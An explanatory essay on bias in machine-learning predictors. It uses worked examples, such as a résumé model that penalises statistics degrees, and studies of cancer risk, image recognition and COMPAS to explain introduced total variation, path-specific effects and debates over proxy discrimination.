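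So positive ITV can occur without finely tuned probabilities. But the percentages don't estimate how often it occurs in real systems, because the graphs and probabilities of real systems are not drawn at random. An ITV of 0.011 also counts the same as one of 0.5. About four in five models had an ITV of 0.01 or less, even though d-connected variables in random models are almost always dependent. Meeting the graphical conditions is therefore weak evidence that a particular model has a problem.

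### Race and family history in cancer prediction

The closest real case comes from medicine. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studies 77,836 adults in the southern United States, using models that predict colorectal cancer within ten years. One important input is whether a person reports a family history of the disease. Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they did not know. Yet they developed the cancer slightly more often (1.5% against 1.3%).

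A blank family history, like a failed initial test, is therefore less informative for one group. In a model without race, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 26% for everyone. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the effect of family history vary with it, the increase was 80% for White participants and a statistically insignificant 2% for Black participants.

The model without race underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants. Black people made up 69.1% of the cohort but only 66.1% of the half it ranked at highest risk. When the model included race, they made up 74.4% of the highest-risk half. This matters because people at higher predicted risk are more likely to get screening.

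The study supports the mechanism, but it did not measure ITV, and the labels already differed between the groups. Family history does not fully explain that difference. Among participants who reported none, Black participants still had 38% higher odds of cancer, which may also reflect access to care and environmental factors. The overall gain in accuracy was also small, with the chance that the model ranks a person who develops cancer above one who does not rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

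Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, reached a similar conclusion with 4,230 patients who had already had colorectal cancer. Including race and ethnicity in the model improved predictions for minority patients and improved results on several fairness measures.

### When knowing the group helps

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of when a model benefits from knowing a person's group. An optimal model gains nothing from the group if the label is independent of the group given the other features, which is the same independence that step 2 of the proof relies on. Otherwise, knowing the group should improve predictions. The music test is an example of what Pfohl and colleagues call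 presentation shift, where the outcome is equally common in every group but the features relate to it differently.

They also propose a way to test for this independence without knowing the graph. An auditor takes a model that does not use the group, reweights the whole population to match one group's distribution of features, and compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. If the performance still differs, the group carries information about the label that the features do not.

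In US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group. The improvements were smaller for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. In that income task, scores for the small "Other" group remained miscalibrated even with the attribute added, until the researchers trained a separate model for each group. Corollary 14 concerns optimal predictors, and a real model may have too little data on a small group to get close to one.

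However, if the other features already reveal the group, adding it as a feature changes little, because the model can infer it from them. Hiding the group is a problem only to the extent that the other features don't reveal it.

### Image recognition

That exception complicates the best-known evidence of amplification from balanced data. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models to recognise actions in photographs from imSitu and objects in photographs from COCO, after balancing the data so that each label appeared about equally often with men and women. They then trained a second classifier to guess the gender of the person shown, either from the correct labels or from the model's outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

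| Balanced dataset | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| imSitu (actions) | 54% | 75% |
| COCO (objects) | 53% | 63% |

Balancing made the labels far less revealing but hardly changed the amount of amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to unlabelled features of the photographs. For example, if children appear more often in photographs of women and in photographs of cooking, a model may predict cooking too often for women.

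Ashurst and colleagues describe this kind of pattern as an example of ITV, but the experiment measured what the 2018 paper calls leakage, and one can rise while the other falls. In the music test without gender as a feature, someone who saw only the scores could guess a student's gender correctly 52.5% of the time. Adding gender makes all four scores different, so that person could always guess correctly, but ITV falls to zero. The experiment's comparison also favours finding leakage, because the second classifier received the models' detailed numerical outputs but only yes/no labels.

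These photographs also contain cues to gender. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, 2023) found them throughout COCO, from average colour values to people's poses. If a model can tell gender from the image, the optimal predictor under cross-entropy has an ITV close to zero. Any extra gap between the groups' scores would then have to come from imperfect training, not from the mechanism in the music test.

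Wang and colleagues trained their models to remove gender cues from their internal representations, which is the opposite of adding gender as a feature. On the original, unbalanced data, this cut amplification by more than half on COCO and by about two thirds on imSitu, but lowered a standard accuracy measure by about 1.2 points for COCO and 2.3 points for imSitu. Removing gender cues makes sense if the aim is to stop outputs from revealing gender, but in the music test, hiding gender creates the gap.

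Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) later refined the measurement in *DPA*. They note that leakage cannot show whether gender influences a model's prediction of cooking or cooking influences its prediction of gender. Their measure separates the two effects by comparing how well gender predicts the labels with how well it predicts the model's outputs. It divides the difference between these two values by their sum, so the same difference counts for more when the data had little bias to begin with.

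In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) prove results about how training affects the difference in error between two groups. They compare one model trained on both groups with separate models for each. The joint model can widen the difference even when the groups are the same size, and stopping training early or adjusting the penalty on large weights can reduce this effect. Differences in error are not ITV either, but these results show that such differences can depend on training choices that the theory of optimal predictors leaves out.

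*BRIDGE the Gap* measured the group gap directly in automated scoring of five science questions. The labels already had a gap in top scores between English learners and other students, and the models widened it by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Responses from high-scoring English learners made up less than 1% of the total. Adding 20 synthetic examples of such responses to the training data for each question reduced the widening on four questions and slightly increased it on the other.

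## Scoring degrees: how a harmless feature can carry the effect of gender

Ashurst and colleagues give a third example, in which a model scores résumés. The gap between men and women is smaller in the model's predictions than in its labels, so ITV is negative. Yet the model penalises a degree that nobody considers less valuable. To detect this, an auditor has to examine how gender affects the score as well as the difference between the two groups' averages.

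### Effects along a single path

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and can change only the variables downstream of that variable. Someone who observes that an applicant chose a mostly male department can infer that the applicant is probably a man, but intervening to move an applicant into that department does not change the applicant's gender.

A path-specific effect, which Pearl defined in 2001, is the result of an intervention that travels along some causal paths and not others. The attribute changes from a0 to a1 on the chosen paths, and every other path behaves as if it were still a0. The effect on a variable V is

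PSE(V) = E(V with a1 on the chosen paths and a0 elsewhere) − E(V with a0 everywhere).

The Berkeley admissions dispute is the standard illustration. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) puts the difference in admission rates at 14% in favour of men. Gender can affect admission directly or through the choice of department. To find the effect through department, we imagine that men choose departments as women do, but committees still treat them as men. To find the direct effect, we imagine that men keep their own choices, but committees treat them as women.

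Suppose one department admits 30% of its applicants and another admits 60%, regardless of gender. Three quarters of the women apply to the first department, but a quarter of the men do. The university then admits 37.5% of women and 52.5% of men. The entire 15-point difference comes through the choice of department, and the direct effect of gender is zero.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who analysed the real admissions in 1975, treated the direct path as unfair and the path through department as fair. They found that, after adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher admission rate than men. Plečko and Bareinboim note that society may still be to blame for the incentives that keep women out of some departments, even if the university is not.

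### A penalty for statistics

In the résumé example, human reviewers score applicants, and a model learns to predict their scores from the applicant's degree alone. The reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either maths or statistics, then add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women, so every man gets 6 and every woman gets 4. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians.

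Under mean squared error, the optimal model outputs the average score for each degree:

- maths: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
- statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The model takes 1.2 points off every statistician's score, including men's, because most statisticians are women. The reviewers never marked anyone down for studying statistics.

With equal numbers of men and women, 80% of the men and 20% of the women have a maths degree. The average prediction is 5.36 for men and 4.64 for women, a gap of 0.72. The gap in the labels is 2, so ITV = 0.72 − 2 = −1.28. An audit of group gaps would correctly find that the model had reduced the inequality, but it would miss the penalty on statistics degrees.

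To capture the penalty, Ashurst and colleagues define the path-specific introduced effect (PSIE). For a set P of paths from the attribute to the label and to the prediction,

PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|,

where both effects are along the paths in P. In this example, P contains the path from gender through degree to the prediction and the path from gender through degree to the label. If men chose degrees as women do, their average prediction would fall by 0.72. Their average score from the reviewers would not change, because the reviewers value both degrees equally. The PSIE is therefore 0.72 − 0 = 0.72.

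The size of the PSIE depends on how strongly a degree indicates gender. The penalty on statistics is the reviewers' 2-point bias multiplied by 0.6, the difference in the share of men between the two degrees. The effect along the path is this penalty multiplied by 0.6 again, because the share of mathematicians also differs by 0.6 between men and women. If one degree were 90% men and the other 90% women, the PSIE would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28, and if both were evenly mixed, it would be zero.

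Labels that many people would accept as fair can produce the same problem. In a variant of the example, the reviewers ignore gender and reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. Suppose they add 1 point for experience and subtract 1 if it is missing, and that 80% of men and 20% of women have it, whichever degree they hold. The model then gives maths graduates 5.36 and statistics graduates 4.64. Statistics graduates are as likely to have coding experience as maths graduates of the same gender, but they score lower because fewer of them are men.

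The path from gender through degree to the prediction also carries an effect of gender that reached the labels by another route. An auditor who saw only the finished model could easily miss this and approve it. Degree is a reasonable criterion for the job, and if the path from gender through degree to the reviewers' scores is fair, the matching path to the prediction looks fair too. Ashurst and colleagues therefore warn against calling a path to a prediction fair without considering how training produced it. Here, the auditor would need to know what the reviewers rewarded and which inputs the model lacked.

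### When training rewards the effect

A graph creates an incentive for a positive PSIE if it is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has one. Theorem 17 of the 2022 paper shows that this happens exactly when one of the chosen paths follows the arrows from the attribute to a requisite feature and then to the prediction.

One half of the proof covers the case where no chosen path passes through a requisite feature. Changing the attribute along the chosen paths then has no effect on the prediction of an optimal predictor that uses only requisite features, so the PSIE cannot be positive.

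The other half reuses the constructed models from Theorem 11. These models have only one active path from the attribute to the prediction, so the effect along it equals the whole group gap in the predictions. They have at most one active path from the attribute to the label, so the effect on the label is either zero or the whole label gap. The PSIE is therefore at least as large as the ITV, which is positive by construction.

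The condition is narrower than the one for ITV, where any d-connection between the attribute and a requisite feature is enough. Suppose birthplace influences both race and a feature, but race does not affect the feature. The feature can then widen the gap between racial groups, but it cannot carry an effect of race.

Ashurst and colleagues left open whether P-admissible losses, such as mean squared error, allow a stricter condition. These losses don't allow one when the chosen paths lead only to the prediction, because there is then no effect on the label to subtract. The answer is unknown when some of the paths lead to the label. So no counterpart of Corollary 14 guarantees that adding the attribute as a feature removes the incentive for a PSIE.

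### Adding gender when the labels are unfair

Adding gender as an input removes the penalty on statistics in this example. The reviewers' scores depend on gender and not on degree, so the model predicts 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. But the gap between its predictions for men and women rises from 0.72 to 2, because it now reproduces the reviewers' bias in full.

| Model | Men (maths / statistics) | Women (maths / statistics) | Gap | PSIE through degree | ITV | Squared error |
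| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree only | 5.6 / 4.4 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −1.28 | 0.64 |
| Degree and gender | 6 / 6 | 4 / 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with gender, then given the average gender for everyone | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The music test led to the opposite advice because its labels had no gap, so a model that matched them had no gap either. With biased reviewers, a model with an ITV of zero matches the gap in their labels, so women lose 2 points.

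The coding variant is harder to judge. If the model receives gender but not coding experience, it gives every man 5.6 and every woman 4.4. The penalty on statistics disappears and ITV is zero, but the model now deducts points from a woman with coding experience for being a woman, which the reviewers never did. Coding experience is the better feature to add because the model can then match every score without using degree or gender.

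### Blocking one path can load another

A developer might keep gender as an input but forbid its direct effect on the prediction. The best rule under this constraint gives maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4, the same scores as a model that never receives gender. Blocking the unfair path moves part of its effect onto the path through degree.

Ashurst and colleagues raise this as a risk for existing methods of path-specific fairness. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser's 2018 method constrains unfair effects during training, while Chiappa's 2019 method corrects predictions when the model is in use. Both focus on the paths that someone has labelled unfair. Ashurst and colleagues consider the risk clearest for methods that constrain training, and argue that developers also need to check effects along paths they consider fair.

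*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) reports the shift in a simulation. The outcome was the sum of two allowed features minus a protected attribute, plus noise, and the attribute was correlated with both features. Penalising the network for responding directly to the attribute moved that response from about −1 to 0, but it also reduced the response to each allowed feature from about 1 to about 0.5. The network had used the allowed features to recover some of the attribute's forbidden effect.

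Edström and colleagues therefore require a fair predictor to show no effect along forbidden paths and to respond along allowed paths as the labels do. The second requirement in effect means a PSIE of zero on every allowed path. They state both requirements in terms of derivatives, which suit continuous attributes such as age.

For a direct forbidden path from an attribute x and an allowed path from a feature w, they prove that a predictor can meet both demands if and only if

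∂²E(Y | causes of Y) / ∂w∂x = 0.

In words, the effect of the allowed feature on the label must not depend on the protected attribute. A predictor that ignores x responds to w the same way for everyone, so it can match the labels only if they also depend on w the same way for everyone. Conversely, if the effects of x and w add up, the developer can learn both effects and then hold x constant.

The degrees example meets this condition, with differences in place of derivatives. The reviewers' bias is the same for both degrees. A developer can therefore train the model with gender and then enter the average gender for everyone, which gives every applicant a score of 5. The squared error rises to 1, but only because it measures distance from biased scores.

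Now suppose the reviewers gave 5 to every man and to women with a statistics degree, but only 3 to women with a maths degree. A maths degree would lower a woman's score by 2 points but not affect a man's. A model that doesn't use gender must give the degree the same effect for everyone, so it cannot match the labels for both men and women.

Edström and colleagues' method trades the two demands off against each other when they conflict. They first train an unconstrained network with the protected attribute as an input. They then retrain it with one penalty for responding to the attribute and another for changing its response to allowed features. In the additive simulation, stronger penalties improved both measures. In a simulation that multiplied the attribute by the features, stronger penalties reduced the forbidden effect but did not bring the allowed effects closer to the labels.

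They also predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, forbidding direct effects of race, sex and age but allowing effects through prior offences and the severity of the charge. The constrained models mostly had similar accuracy. The version with a strong penalty on both kinds of path preserved the allowed effects far better than the others, but its forbidden effects were slightly larger.

### Is the degree a proxy for gender?

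It is natural to say that the model uses degree as a proxy for gender, but researchers disagree about what that means. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, distinguish two kinds of variable that a sensitive attribute can influence. A *resolving variable* is one whose dependence on the attribute we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department at Berkeley. A *proxy* is one that we think should not affect the prediction, such as a name. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy,

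P(Ŷ | do(proxy = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(proxy = p′)),

where "do" marks an intervention.

The degree-only model passes if we treat degree as a resolving variable, because gender affects its output only through degree, but fails if we treat degree as a proxy, because changing an applicant's degree from statistics to maths adds 1.2 points. Kilbertus and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that PSIE can help with it, since a feature that carries a larger effect of gender to the prediction than to the label is probably a harmful proxy.

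A legal definition by Prince and Schwarcz gives a similar result. As *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) summarises it, proxy discrimination occurs when a feature predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic itself affects the outcome, perhaps through a variable the model lacks. Degree fits this description whether the reviewers are biased or reward coding experience. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* also notes that the 2017 definition could flag an applicant's major even if the major hardly affected their prospects. PSIE avoids that problem by measuring the size of the effect.

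Proxy discrimination has no single agreed definition. The survey *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) found definitions based on statistical dependence, on causal effects and on intentions, and concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns.

### What data can reveal about paths

An auditor can estimate ITV from group averages. PSIE is harder to estimate, because estimating path-specific effects usually requires knowing the causal graph and sometimes the exact functions relating its variables. More data does not remove this difficulty. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that two graphs can produce the same joint distribution of attribute, features, labels and predictions, yet differ in whether the attribute affects the optimal predictor's output along a path that bypasses the resolving variables.

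Even the right graph may not be enough to identify path effects. Suppose better-prepared students prefer certain departments and are also more likely to get in anywhere. Comparing admission rates across departments would then mix the effect of the department with the effect of preparation. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) points out that general methods for identifying path effects assume that the unobserved influences on different variables are independent. It finds that well-known experiments by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser on the Adult census dataset do not meet the conditions that guarantee identification.

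One response is to report a range of effect sizes. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use the data to find a set of plausible graphs, discard those that contradict expert knowledge, and calculate which effect sizes are compatible with the rest. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number from a doubtful graph, but if the range is wide, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a feature is harmful.

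### Whether gender is a separable cause

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, raises a deeper objection to the idea of changing someone's race or gender while holding other things fixed. She argues that this reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. If race is instead a social category formed by institutions such as slavery and segregation, it shapes what a person's other characteristics mean, so no two people can differ only in race. She also argues that calling an act "discrimination" both describes and condemns it, so measuring a causal effect cannot establish discrimination without a moral theory of what is fair.

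Her argument is about race, but she expects a modified version to apply to sex. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) develops that version for diagrams with an arrow from sex to choice of department. Such a diagram assumes that sex is a cause separate from these patterns of choice, and that the arrow could be changed without changing sex. If the association of maths with men is part of gender as a social category, then gender does not simply cause the choice of degree.

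*Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), an essay on path-specific effects, develops the moral side of the objection. Its example is Jamal, a hypothetical Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart could be a student at the same school with a 3.7, or with a 3.9 to allow for the racial gap within the school, or a student at a mostly white school nearby with a 3.82 to allow for the national gap. Causal facts don't determine which comparison is right. According to the essay, people first judge which outcomes are wrong and then label the paths to fit, so the causal analysis adds little.

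The degrees example partly supports this, since many people would call the path through degree fair until they saw the penalty on statistics. But the causal analysis gives the reason for changing their minds, which is that the reviewers themselves don't value one degree over the other. Ashurst and colleagues accept that the step from a causal effect to a moral judgement is "far from resolved".

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) replies to the objection about separability. Experiments on discrimination change a signal of race, such as the name on a résumé, rather than race itself. Causal tests can therefore detect discrimination even if race is socially constructed, although deciding what counts as a signal of race takes sociological and moral judgement. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine the related view, dominant in causal inference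 research, that the effect of race is the effect of perceived race.

A test of signals works for the direct path, where reviewers respond to an applicant's apparent gender, but not for the path through degree, which begins long before anyone writes a résumé. An auditor could still find the penalty on statistics without intervening on gender, by giving the reviewers and the model the same résumés before and after changing the degree. The reviewers' scores would stay the same, while the model's would change by 1.2 points. Multiplying 1.2 by the observed 0.6 difference in degree choice gives the PSIE of 0.72.

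Someone who accepts Kohler-Hausmann's argument could still doubt that changing the degree leaves reviewers' reading of the rest of the résumé unchanged. If reviewers see maths as a male subject, a woman's maths degree may change how they read everything else about her.
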